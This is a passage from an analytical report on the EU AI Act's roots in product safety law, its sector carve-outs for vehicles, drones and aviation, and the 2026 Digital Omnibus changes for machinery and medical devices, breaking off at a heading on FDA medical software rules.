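The documents give much stronger evidence that product law shaped the EU's AI proposal than that earlier permissions for AI did. The opening of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) traces the proposal to von der Leyen's promise, the White Paper and its consultation, and requests from the European Council and the Parliament, none of which is a sector permission. The impact assessment presents the New Legislative Framework as a general method, with medical devices, toys, radio equipment and electrical appliances as examples. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, likewise identify the EU's values and consistency with its existing regulatory instruments as two reference points for the drafting.

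One possible precedent concerns automated systems directly. The impact assessment mentions new vehicle rules, due to apply from July 2022, that would require makers of automated vehicles to assess risks, including those from AI, and to run a risk management system throughout the vehicle's life. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires risk management throughout a system's life. The Commission knew of the vehicle rules when it wrote its proposal, so they could have influenced it. However, it listed them as legal background, not as a model, and risk management was already familiar from medical devices and other products, so the similarity does not prove that the Commission borrowed from the vehicle rules.

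The Commission also intended the general AI law to influence rules for specific products. It planned the AI Act as the first of three steps, followed by new liability rules and revised safety laws for particular products. These later measures could build on the Act's definitions of an AI system and of high risk. The Commission proposed a new regulation on machinery on the same day as the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*.

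The dates also support this conclusion. The New Approach is older than California's test permits and the devices on the FDA's AI list, and the 2008 reform did not concern AI. The EU has since applied the same method to cybersecurity, where no earlier AI permission led to the law. *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* (Chiara, 2025) describes the EU's 2024 law on the cybersecurity of connected products as a horizontal law that takes a product safety approach.

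The AI Act took its template from general product law. Among sector-specific laws, medical device law has the best claim to have shaped the Act, because its classes determine which medical AI is high-risk and because it already treated software as a product. But the EU wrote that law for all kinds of medical devices, not just those that use AI.

### Product tools and fundamental rights

Product law covers goods such as lifts, which can injure people but do not decide who gets a job. The European Commission said in April 2021 that its AI proposals would address high risks to safety and to fundamental rights equally, but many legal scholars doubt that a product law can do so.

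Almada and Petit's *The EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as a hybrid of two traditions in EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. They argue that a law which joins the two may not work unless its drafters allow for how differently each tradition is built. They examine this problem through three themes from writing on law and technology: path dependence, the pacing problem (technology changes faster than law) and the regulatory lens (the choice of legal frame affects what a regulator sees). The 2022 working paper of the same title has "a mismatch between means and ends" in place of the regulatory lens.

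Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which suits product safety better than fundamental rights. If a saw's guard fails once in 100,000 uses, the maker can estimate the injuries, add a sensor and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. But a hiring program that marks women down because they are women violates their right to equal treatment, however rarely it does so. Other harms to rights come from many small intrusions, none of them severe by itself. Kaminski and Selbst argue that an approach built on reducing risk assumes that AI will be adopted and that some remaining harm to rights is acceptable.

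The AI Act is also enforced differently from the EU's data protection law. Under the data protection law, people can complain to an authority and, if dissatisfied, sue it in a national court, which can refer questions to the EU's highest court. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation of some decisions, but Kaminski and Selbst find no individual right of redress in it. The Act leaves redress to other laws, and its main supervisors are authorities that oversee products on the market. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the duties with the most force are those an auditor can check, such as risk plans, technical files and registration. Smuha and Yeung are also skeptical of the Act because it leaves much of the important work to companies without adequate oversight.

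The Act does contain some tools from the rights tradition. It bans certain practices, requires some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and lets national rights authorities demand a provider's documentation. These additions weaken the criticism but leave the approval procedure unchanged.

The main reply to the critics is that the EU had few alternatives. It can legislate only where the treaties between its member states give it the power, and the need to protect fundamental rights does not by itself give it that power. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonize national laws for the sake of the common market, and the Parliament had already asked for a law on that basis in 2017. The EU also had decades of experience in product safety, with working institutions and companies that knew the procedure,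 all of which it would have had to develop for a new system.

The EU's treaty powers explain why the AI Act had to be a market law, but not why it became a product safety law. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, also relies on Article 114 but does not put platforms through conformity assessment. The EU's experience with product approval is a better explanation. It is also a form of path dependence, since every sector that joined the framework added assessors and officials who knew how to use it. This does not make the result bad. For AI in lifts or medical devices, a separate approval system would have meant two sets of paperwork for one product. The case for product approval is weaker in hiring and policing, where the EU had to bring in the procedure from other fields.

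### Late standards and models without a single purpose

The New Legislative Framework depends on standards, and the AI Act became law before its standards were ready. Lewis and colleagues (2025) report that the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for standards in ten areas and that a joint committee was still working on them. These standards were to apply to AI in general, and the paper calls standards for AI in particular fields, such as medical devices, "a distant prospect". The brain-scan company would therefore have to work out with its notified body what level of accuracy is appropriate for finding bleeds.

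The delay in standards also affects who assesses a system. Under Article 43(1), a provider of a biometric system may do its own assessment only if it has applied harmonized standards or common specifications. If neither exists, it must use a notified body. Toy makers face a similar rule, but they have had standards for decades.

Writing standards for rights is also harder than writing them for physical hazards because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, methods for managing risks to rights are much less mature than those for health and safety. Large multinational companies supply most of the experts, because the work is slow and technical and smaller organizations struggle to keep up. Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, but the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonized standards. Few people outside industry had minded paying for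 standards on industrial safety, but the paywall became much harder to defend once standards began to affect people's rights. Kaminski and Selbst report Almada's view that the law on connected products avoids many of these problems because its subject is much more technical.

General-purpose models caused a different problem, because a conformity assessment checks whether a product is safe for its intended purpose. Kaminski and Selbst say the Act is based on the assumption that one company develops an AI system and another uses it for a particular purpose. A large language model can write poems, summarize medical notes or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it may be unable to change the underlying model.

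The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models. Smuha and Yeung recount that the Council, which represents the member states, added modest provisions in December 2022, as ChatGPT was attracting wide attention. The Parliament asked for stricter ones in June 2023. The final Act covers these models in a separate chapter. All their providers must disclose certain information, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce that risk. The models do not need a CE mark or assessment by a notified body.

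Even so, the chapter keeps part of the older method by setting broad legal duties and leaving the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office organized the drafting, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the code in August 2025. Under Article 53(4), providers can rely on such a code to show compliance until a harmonized standard replaces it.

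## Keeping cars, aircraft and drones under their own rules

Because cars, drones and trains fall under Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to them only through their own sector laws. The level of protection therefore depends on the rules the European Commission writes for each sector.

### What "taken into account" requires

Article 2(2) creates this carve-out by listing the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, rewrote the list. It now contains Article 6(1), which classifies these systems as high-risk, a new Article 60a on trials in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. The Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes apply only once a sector's own law contains the Act's high-risk requirements.

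Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 102 AI Act*, add a nearly identical clause to each of eight older laws. These laws cover airport security equipment, farm vehicles, motorcycles, marine equipment, railways, the approval of motor vehicles, civil aviation and general vehicle safety. Article 109, on vehicle safety, provides that the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts technical rules for automated vehicles that concern AI safety components.

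The Commission must therefore consider these requirements each time it adopts such a rule. EU acts must also give reasons, so a rule on driving software that ignored the requirements altogether would be open to challenge in the EU's courts. But the clause leaves the Commission a lot of freedom:

- It need not copy the requirements. Recital 49 tells it to consider the technical and regulatory features of each sector and not to interfere with existing authorities and assessment procedures.
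- The duty arises only when the Commission adopts a rule. It has no deadline for adopting one, and older rules stay as they are.
- The clause covers only Articles 8 to 15. It leaves out the duties of providers and users in the next section of the Act, including the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and the duty to report serious incidents.

The legislators chose firmer wording for machinery, which they moved to Section B in 2026. The Commission must ensure that its new machinery rules reflect the AI requirements and give a consistent level of protection, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Since the legislators did not use this wording for cars or aircraft, "taken into account" probably requires less. They do expect the Commission to act. They wrote in a recital of the same law that the sector rules "will, in due course, incorporate requirements corresponding to" Articles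 8 to 15, but the recital isn't binding and sets no date.

Under Article 60a, a member state may now let companies test Section B products in real conditions to check whether their AI meets Articles 8 to 15, even if no rule for that product contains those requirements yet. The state must first notify the Commission and adopt a framework for the tests that ensures a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Each company must agree on a test plan with the authority.

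### How a driverless car gets approval

The main EU rules for driverless cars are older than the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets type-approval rules for the automated driving systems of driverless vehicles. It covers carrying passengers or goods within a defined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking.

The vehicle's maker applies to a national approval authority with a description of the sensors, maps and software architecture. It must define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which it designed the system. It must also explain what the vehicle does when something fails, how it chose its traffic scenarios, and the results of its own tests. The application also includes an operating manual and a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The company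 may keep its most confidential analyses on its premises, but the authority can inspect them there.

A risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although a maker may justify a different measure. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would cover about 5.5 million hours a year, so the target would allow roughly one death every two years.

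The authority, or a technical service working for it, reviews the file and audits the maker's safety management system, which needs a certificate valid for up to three years. It then tests selected functions on a track, observes the vehicle in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual components to see how the system reacts. Makers may use computer simulation for situations that are hard to stage if they show that it matches reality, but simulation cannot replace the physical tests.

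Some of the pass marks are exact. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian at first, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation's figures follow this formula:

time to collision = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the speed at which the two vehicles are closing, β is the maximum braking deceleration, ρ is the time the system needs to start braking, and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the result is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 meters. If the other vehicle was visible beforehand and leaves more time than that, the car must avoid the crash. A bus with standing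 passengers cannot brake as hard, so its threshold is 3.63 seconds. The accuracy requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act contains no such numbers.

After approval, the maker must notify the authorities and the Commission without delay if the system is operating during a collision that injures someone or causes serious damage. The maker has one month to report certain other problems, such as operation outside the design domain or a failure to reach a safe stop. Every year it must also send the approval authority data on how the system has performed in use.

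Until March 2026, driverless vehicles could enter the market only under a small-series scheme, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) then made unlimited production possible for one of the three uses, automated valet parking, because the technology was ready and UN rules on steering and braking now covered such vehicles. In return, it added technical requirements specific to parking. It also extended the safety management duties from a maker's suppliers to any organization that helps develop, build or deploy the system.

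This amendment does not mention the AI Act in its recitals or articles, although the Act had been in force for 19 months. Article 109 did not yet apply, so the omission does not show that the Commission ignored its duty. The article took effect only when the Omnibus entered into force, three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 109* (2026) ties the duty to the legal power that the Commission used for both car regulations. The next AI rule under that power, perhaps one lifting the small-series limit for robotaxis, will show how seriously the Commission takes the duty.

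### Car rules compared with the AI Act

| Subject | AI Act | Driverless car regulation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9: find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Hazard analysis and an audited safety management system, also for the system's whole life | Very little on fundamental rights |
| Data | Article 10: relevant and representative data for training, validation and testing, with checks for bias | Records of the data behind simulations, evidence for scenario assumptions, and an account of data processing if the system keeps learning | No general standard for training data |
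| Logging | Article 12: automatic records of events over the system's life | Records of 17 kinds of event, with time, position and software version | Small: six months of storage is only a recommendation |
| Human oversight | Article 14: people can monitor the system, override it and stop it | An operator, if the maker includes one, can request a stop but may not drive | Nobody has to watch the vehicle |

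The two laws' risk management rules match well for physical safety. The car regulation also has one explicit rule on equal treatment, which bars the system from weighing people by their personal characteristics if harm to someone is unavoidable. Otherwise, the regulation does not require makers to look for harm to rights. For example, a company that relies on a remote operator must install cameras that show the passenger space, but the regulation leaves the privacy consequences largely to data protection law.

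The gap in data rules is harder to justify. Suppose a company trained its system on images with few wheelchair users, so the system detected them less reliably. Article 10 would require the company to look for this kind of shortage in its data. The car regulation lists wheelchair users among the people a vehicle must detect, so a test might reveal a serious weakness. However, the authority can stage only a limited number of situations, and the regulation does not require the company to compare detection rates between groups of people.

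The car regulation's logging rules are more useful to an investigator than Article 12, because they specify what the vehicle must record and require the data to survive a crash. The recorded events include emergency maneuvers, detected collisions, system failures and requests to a remote operator.

The AI Act's rules on human oversight would be the most awkward to copy into the car regulation, which assumes that the vehicle will handle failures itself by stopping in the safest possible place. Passengers must be able to request such a stop, and a remote operator may also request one, but neither drives the car. Article 14 of the AI Act adjusts oversight to a system's autonomy and context, so it might not require someone to watch every car, but the Commission would have to decide what it does require. This is a good reason to give the Commission some freedom in adapting the oversight rules,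 but it doesn't justify the same freedom for the rules on training data.

### How the EU sorts drone flights

The EU's drone rules, in Commission Implementing Regulation 2019/947, put flights into three categories according to risk.

- The open category is for low-risk flights, which need no prior authorization. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within 120 meters of the surface and keep away from crowds. The pilot must normally keep it in sight, and it may not drop material or carry dangerous goods.
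- The specific category is for flights that break one of these limits. The operator must assess the risk and usually needs an authorization from the national aviation authority.
- The certified category is for the most dangerous flights, such as those carrying people. The drone and its operator both need certificates, and the pilot may need a license.

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with a 10-kilogram drone to a village six kilometers away, with a pilot monitoring the flight from a control room. The flight is not in the open category because the pilot can't see the drone. The drone carries neither people nor dangerous goods and avoids crowds, so the flight probably falls in the specific category rather than the certified one.

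A company in this category can avoid an individual authorization if its flight fits a standard scenario, which requires only a declaration. The standard scenario for flights beyond the pilot's sight requires the operator to control the ground below, which isn't practical on a delivery route, so the company must submit a risk assessment. The usual method scores the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the population below, and the danger to other aircraft. Together these scores determine one of six assurance levels, and a higher level requires stronger evidence about the drone, the crew and the procedures. The company can lower its score by, for example, routing the drone over fields or fitting a parachute. If the authority accepts the assessment, it authorizes the operation on stated conditions.

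If the company then wants to use the same drone in a city center, it needs a new assessment, and the authority may require certification, because there are more people under the route even though the software has not changed.

Under the AI Act, an AI program that chooses a safe landing spot for a drone is probably a safety component. Article 6(1) makes it high-risk only if aviation law requires an outside body to assess the drone. Even then, the Act's high-risk requirements apply to it only through aviation rules.

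Other AI on the same drone may fall outside the carve-out and directly under the Act. In sUAS News' *The Drone in the Room*, the barrister Richard Ryan gives the example of a camera drone that monitors a crowd and sorts people by biometric features. Its operator must notify those people, regardless of the drone's altitude. Ryan also warns companies that sell systems for detecting hostile drones not to rely on the Act's military exclusion, since many sell the same equipment to stadiums and prisons.

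### Did the drone categories supply the AI Act's risk tiers?

The drone categories could have influenced the AI Act. The Commission adopted them in May 2019, nine months before its White Paper on AI and almost two years before it proposed the Act. Both the drone rules and the Act impose heavier duties where the risk is higher.

The details match poorly, however. The drone rules grade an operation, so one drone can change category when its route changes. The AI Act grades a system's purpose or the product that contains it, mostly through lists in the law. In the middle drone category, a public authority usually examines the individual case before the flight. The AI Act has no equivalent, since providers of most listed high-risk systems assess themselves. The Act also bans some uses of AI, while the drone categories have no tier for forbidden flights. Scaling duties to risk is too common to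 prove that the AI Act borrowed the idea from the drone rules. Medical device law, for example, did it long before either.

The AI Act's drafting history also suggests a source other than the drone categories, since its ninth recital names the New Legislative Framework as the model. An internal document could still show a link to the drone categories, but without such evidence the claim rests on a general resemblance and is unproven.

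The evidence that general AI law influences sector rules is much better than the evidence for the reverse. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a rulemaking plan that responds to the AI Act, and EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the 2019 drone regulations among the rules the agency intends to amend.

### What the aviation agency has proposed

EASA drafts aviation rules, and the Commission adopts the binding ones. Article 108 of the AI Act therefore binds the Commission, but EASA does most of the work of turning the AI requirements into aviation rules. The article also covers more than Section B of Annex I, which lists the EU's main aviation law only as it concerns unmanned aircraft. Article 108 also applies when the Commission writes rules on the airworthiness of crewed aircraft and on air traffic management. In what the legislators called a technical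 correction, the Omnibus added seven more such clauses, for areas including flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

EASA plans to develop a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation, then fit it into the rules for each area.

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The public had three months to comment. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications responding to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains the requirements that Article 108 covers. The proposal focuses on AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, lists transparency, human oversight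 and safety over a system's whole life among the proposal's subjects.

Such specifications describe accepted ways to meet the rules but do not bind companies the way a regulation does. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the regulations for particular areas, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

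The AI Act prompted this work, but much of the content comes from aviation. EASA plans to build on its earlier concept paper, which gave guidance on two levels of machine learning. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 the two cooperate. A third version of the paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds Level 3, or "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules.

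The first proposal would therefore help the maker of a cockpit assistant sooner than a company that wants to fly delivery drones without constant human attention. Guidance for such drones exists only as a draft concept paper. EASA can also go further than the AI Act requires, and its plan includes areas such as aerodromes that Article 108 did not originally cover.

### The case for and against separate rules

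Supporters of separate rules can point to the expertise of vehicle authorities, which have test tracks and engineers who know how a car behaves when a sensor fails. Their rules can be precise, as the time-to-collision formula shows. A separate AI approval would also duplicate paperwork, as it would for lifts and medical devices, and might impose conflicting demands on the same braking software.

International agreements are another reason to keep cars, aircraft and drones under their own rules. The driverless car regulation relies on UN rules for cybersecurity and software updates, and in 2026 the Commission changed several definitions to match the UN's. A separate EU approval for AI would make it harder for companies to use one design in several countries. Aviation depends even more on common standards, because aircraft cross borders every day.

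The argument from international agreements is weaker than it appears, because the EU already adds its own requirements for cars. Its driverless car regulation goes beyond the UN rules it cites. International agreements may be a good reason to keep a single approval procedure, but not to omit rules on training data from it.

The main objection is that people's protection depends on which product they encounter. Suppose a supplier sells the same person-detection software to a lift company, which uses it to stop the doors from closing on passengers, and to the maker of a driverless shuttle. Lifts are in Section A, so if the software counts as a high-risk safety component, the lift company must meet the AI Act's data requirements from August 2028. The shuttle maker will have to meet them only if the Commission has added them to vehicle law by then. But the shuttle must pass demanding pedestrian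 tests that the AI Act does not contain, so the lift's passengers aren't better protected in every way.

The difference is clearest for fundamental rights. Article 77 of the AI Act, which lets rights authorities obtain documentation, does not apply to Section B products. An equality body that suspected a shuttle of detecting some passengers poorly would need to rely on other laws. Transport agencies also deal mainly with industry. EASA's plan names manufacturers, airlines, air traffic controllers, training organizations and national authorities among those affected. It does not name passengers or people who live under drone routes, although the list is open-ended.

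Separate approval is easier to defend than separate levels of protection. The legislators could keep vehicle and aviation authorities in charge and still require the Commission to add the missing rules by a fixed date. They did this for machinery but have set no date for cars or drones.

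## The 2026 changes to which products the AI Act covers

In 2026, makers of machinery and medical devices asked EU legislators to take their products out of the AI Act's direct reach, arguing that demanding product laws already covered them. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, legislators granted the machinery makers' request but not the medical device makers'. Because these sector laws regulate products and were not written to authorize AI, the episode tests whether an established sector regime of any kind can narrow the scope of a general AI law.

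### What companies expected from the overlap

Companies were complaining about overlap before the talks began. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, followed by a workshop with 15 participants. They chose companies and civil society groups from fields such as banking, health care, manufacturing and cars. Most supported the Act's aims, but the companies objected to doing similar work twice.

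Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, thought the Act mostly made explicit what medical device law already implied, for example on data quality and bias. She saw only human oversight as really new. She wanted the company's existing assessor to add the AI requirements to its checklist. The bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules on risk management.

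Some companies feared that the laws would conflict. Medical device law requires clinical evidence before a product gets its CE mark, but some read the AI Act as requiring the mark first. BMW said the Act's definition of a safety component might cover more parts than vehicle type approval does. Cars were already in Section B, but BMW still did not know when the Commission would add the AI requirements to type approval, or whether it would copy or adapt them. Moving a product to Section B can therefore remove a known overlap but leave companies waiting to learn which AI rules will apply.

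These accounts describe expectations, because the high-risk duties had not yet begun. The 90% figure is one bank's estimate, and the German AI Association supported the study. Article 43(3) of the Act already provided something close to the single assessor Soeder wanted. Civil society groups were wary of the changes. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organization, called simplification "often more of a cover for dismantling regulation".

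Hacker and colleagues proposed moving every Section A law to Section B and setting a deadline, such as 2 August 2028, for adding AI rules to each. Any law that still lacked them by then would automatically return to Section A.

### Eight months of negotiation

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Technical standards were late, and many member states had not set up the authorities they needed. The proposal's title lists only the AI Act and the EU's main aviation law as laws to amend, not the Machinery Regulation.

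The Commission dealt with medical devices in a separate proposal in December 2025. The proposal would have fixed the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law, according to *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE. Device makers therefore seemed better placed than machinery makers at the time.

On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a much broader position. It voted to move all the laws in Section A to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) explains. Makers of AI-enabled medical devices would then have relied mainly on the approval procedure in medical device law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Sectoral interplay set to be key sticking point in AI law revision*, reported the same day that Germany wanted sector rules to take precedence over the AI Act.

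Germany increased the pressure on 19 April, when Chancellor Friedrich Merz said at the Hannover Messe, an industrial fair, that he would push to exempt industrial AI where possible from a "regulatory straightjacket" (Reuters, *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*, 2026). But on 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI.

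Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission failed to reach a deal on 28 April but succeeded on 7 May. The German government had hoped for more but decided to approve the deal, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council followed on 29 June, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

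### Machinery moves to Section B

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation of 2023, one of the twelve laws in Section A, to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply directly to AI in products such as forklifts and factory robots.

To bring the requirements back by the August 2028 deadline, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

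Standards for AI in machinery may take longer. Until they exist, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonized standards is presumed to meet the new machinery requirements.

### The mechanism for products that stayed

Medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft are among the products that stayed in Section A. For these products, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit how specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act apply. It can do so only if the sector law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and the limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

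The published law provides for delegated acts under this mechanism, but some summaries differ. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final adoption, and *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, refer to implementing acts.

Who can stop the Commission depends on whether it uses a delegated or an implementing act. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if one of them extends the period. For an implementing act, the Commission usually answers to a committee of national officials, and the Parliament has no veto. The Parliament can therefore reject an exemption in a delegated act that it considers too generous, but it cannot use its veto to widen a narrow one.

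The Commission must adopt the acts by 2 August 2027. If it adopts them on the last day, the objection period will end between November 2027 and February 2028. Companies would then have six to nine months before the duties begin.

The exemptions will probably remove a few requirements at most, unless legislators add AI rules to medical device law. Medical device law already requires the maker of a brain-scan program, for example, to do risk management and clinical evaluation, so the Commission could treat these as equivalent to parts of Articles 9 and 15. This would be harder for human oversight, which Soeder called new. The legislators also wrote in a recital that the AI Act's requirements complement the sector laws "without duplicating them", which leaves little to remove if taken literally.

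The European Parliament and Council also made the procedure easier for Section A products:

- A body that assesses products under sector law can apply once for approval under both laws, if the sector law provides for a joint procedure.
- Existing assessment bodies that meet certain competence requirements can check the AI requirements for now, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
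- The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with both laws.
- By 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on fitting AI checks into existing risk and quality management systems.

The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

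### Later deadlines and products already on sale

The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a year later than planned.

The delay also increases the number of products that may never have to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The legislators wrote in a recital that selling one unit before the duties begin is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first AI-equipped lift in July 2028 could therefore sell identical lifts for years without meeting the AI Act's requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

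The two sections treat a late Commission very differently.

| | Machinery | Medical devices, toys, lifts, watercraft |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI requirements | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission adds them | AI Act, alongside the sector's own law |
| The Commission's task | Add the requirements, to apply by 2 August 2028 | Adopt acts limiting overlapping requirements by 2 August 2027 |
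| Result if the Commission is late | Only the existing machinery rules apply | The AI Act's high-risk duties apply in full from 2 August 2028 |

A delay would spare machinery makers the new duties but leave device makers facing the full overlap. Machinery makers therefore gained a more favorable default as well as a different set of rules.

### Why the two industries got different results

The official reasons do not explain why the legislators treated machinery differently from medical devices. In recital 42 they cited possible overlaps, the need for simpler rules and the specific nature of the machinery sector, but device makers could have made all three arguments about their own sector.

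Both industries were also well organized. The machinery makers' association VDMA argued that existing law already strictly regulated machine safety, including the use of AI, according to PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents the medical technology industry, had asked from the start for AI requirements to go into medical device law, and it also lobbied through joint letters. DIGITALEUROPE supported both industries and led a letter with more than 50 associations. It praised the result for machinery but said the legislators had "dropped the ball" on medical technology.

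The most likely explanation is that a powerful government backed the change for machinery. Merz had asked for relief for industrial AI, not for health care. The Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A, while most governments opposed weakening the rules. Moving only machinery met part of Germany's demand and left eleven of the twelve laws in place. This is an inference from the parties' positions, since the recital does not mention a bargain.

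Device makers could also still get what they wanted through the revision of medical device law, which was under way, and MedTech Europe now intends to pursue the issue there. If negotiators left the problem to that process, the Commission's December proposal may have weakened the device makers' case in the Omnibus talks by making their problem look less urgent.

The outcome also suggests that path dependence alone does not explain the changes. Device makers, like machinery makers, had approval files, trained staff and assessors to protect. If such investments were enough to reshape a general law, both industries should have won. The overlap gave each industry an argument, but political support probably decided whose argument succeeded.

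### Less duplication or a weaker common floor

Supporters of the move say it spares companies from complying with two laws for one machine. According to DIGITALEUROPE, it saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. This industry estimate is based on a March 2025 study by Kilian and two colleagues, published before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Kilian also co-wrote the interview study, and the German AI Association was involved in both, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

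DIGITALEUROPE also says that manufacturers will no longer face "double conformity assessment", although the AI Act already placed its requirements within the sector's assessment. The duplication was mainly in requirements and paperwork. Manufacturers will still have to meet AI requirements once the Commission adds them to machinery law, so the saving is the difference between complying with one coordinated set of rules and complying with two. Nobody can calculate it until the Commission has written the new rules.

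Hacker and colleagues make a better case for the sector approach by arguing that sector rules can use more suitable tests. Article 15 of the AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, but a diagnostic program that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate if only one patient in a hundred is ill. Medical device law requires a clinical evaluation and a favorable balance of benefits and risks. This argument is at least as strong for medical devices, which stayed in Section A, as for machinery.

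The trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue the opposing case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind boxes, the emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They say the Omnibus leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

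Their complaint about limbo applies mainly to the postponement, which also delays the rules for lifts and medical devices until August 2028. The Commission must also include logging in the machinery rules, which should provide the missing record. Their warning about standards is stronger, because a presumption of compliance does little for a worker until the law contains the corresponding requirement.

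Workers could also lose rights that the Commission does not have to restore. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using high-risk AI in the workplace. That duty no longer applies to AI covered by machinery law, and the new machinery rules do not have to reflect it, though other labor law may still require notice in some countries. The Commission can add "health and safety requirements," but it is unclear how far this power extends to duties that protect only fundamental rights. It could require checks for bias that also affects safety, such as when a vision system detects some workers less reliably than others.

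In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the Omnibus from the other side, arguing that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy time. Calling the changes cosmetic is fair for products under the eleven laws still in Section A, whose makers mostly got later dates and the possibility of exemptions. It is less convincing for machinery, where the legislators changed which law applies.

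The legislators set a deadline for machinery but did not adopt the fallback that Hacker and colleagues proposed, an automatic return to Section A. That fallback could have reduced the risk for workers.

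## Medical software: planned updates and human review

Two American rules on medical software closely resemble provisions in general AI laws. One lets a manufacturer change a device after the FDA has cleared it, provided the agency approved the change in advance. The other excludes software from device law if a health professional can check the basis for its advice. Any general AI law also has to settle when to treat an updated system as a new one and how much human review should count in a system's favor.

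### The FDA's plan for software that changes

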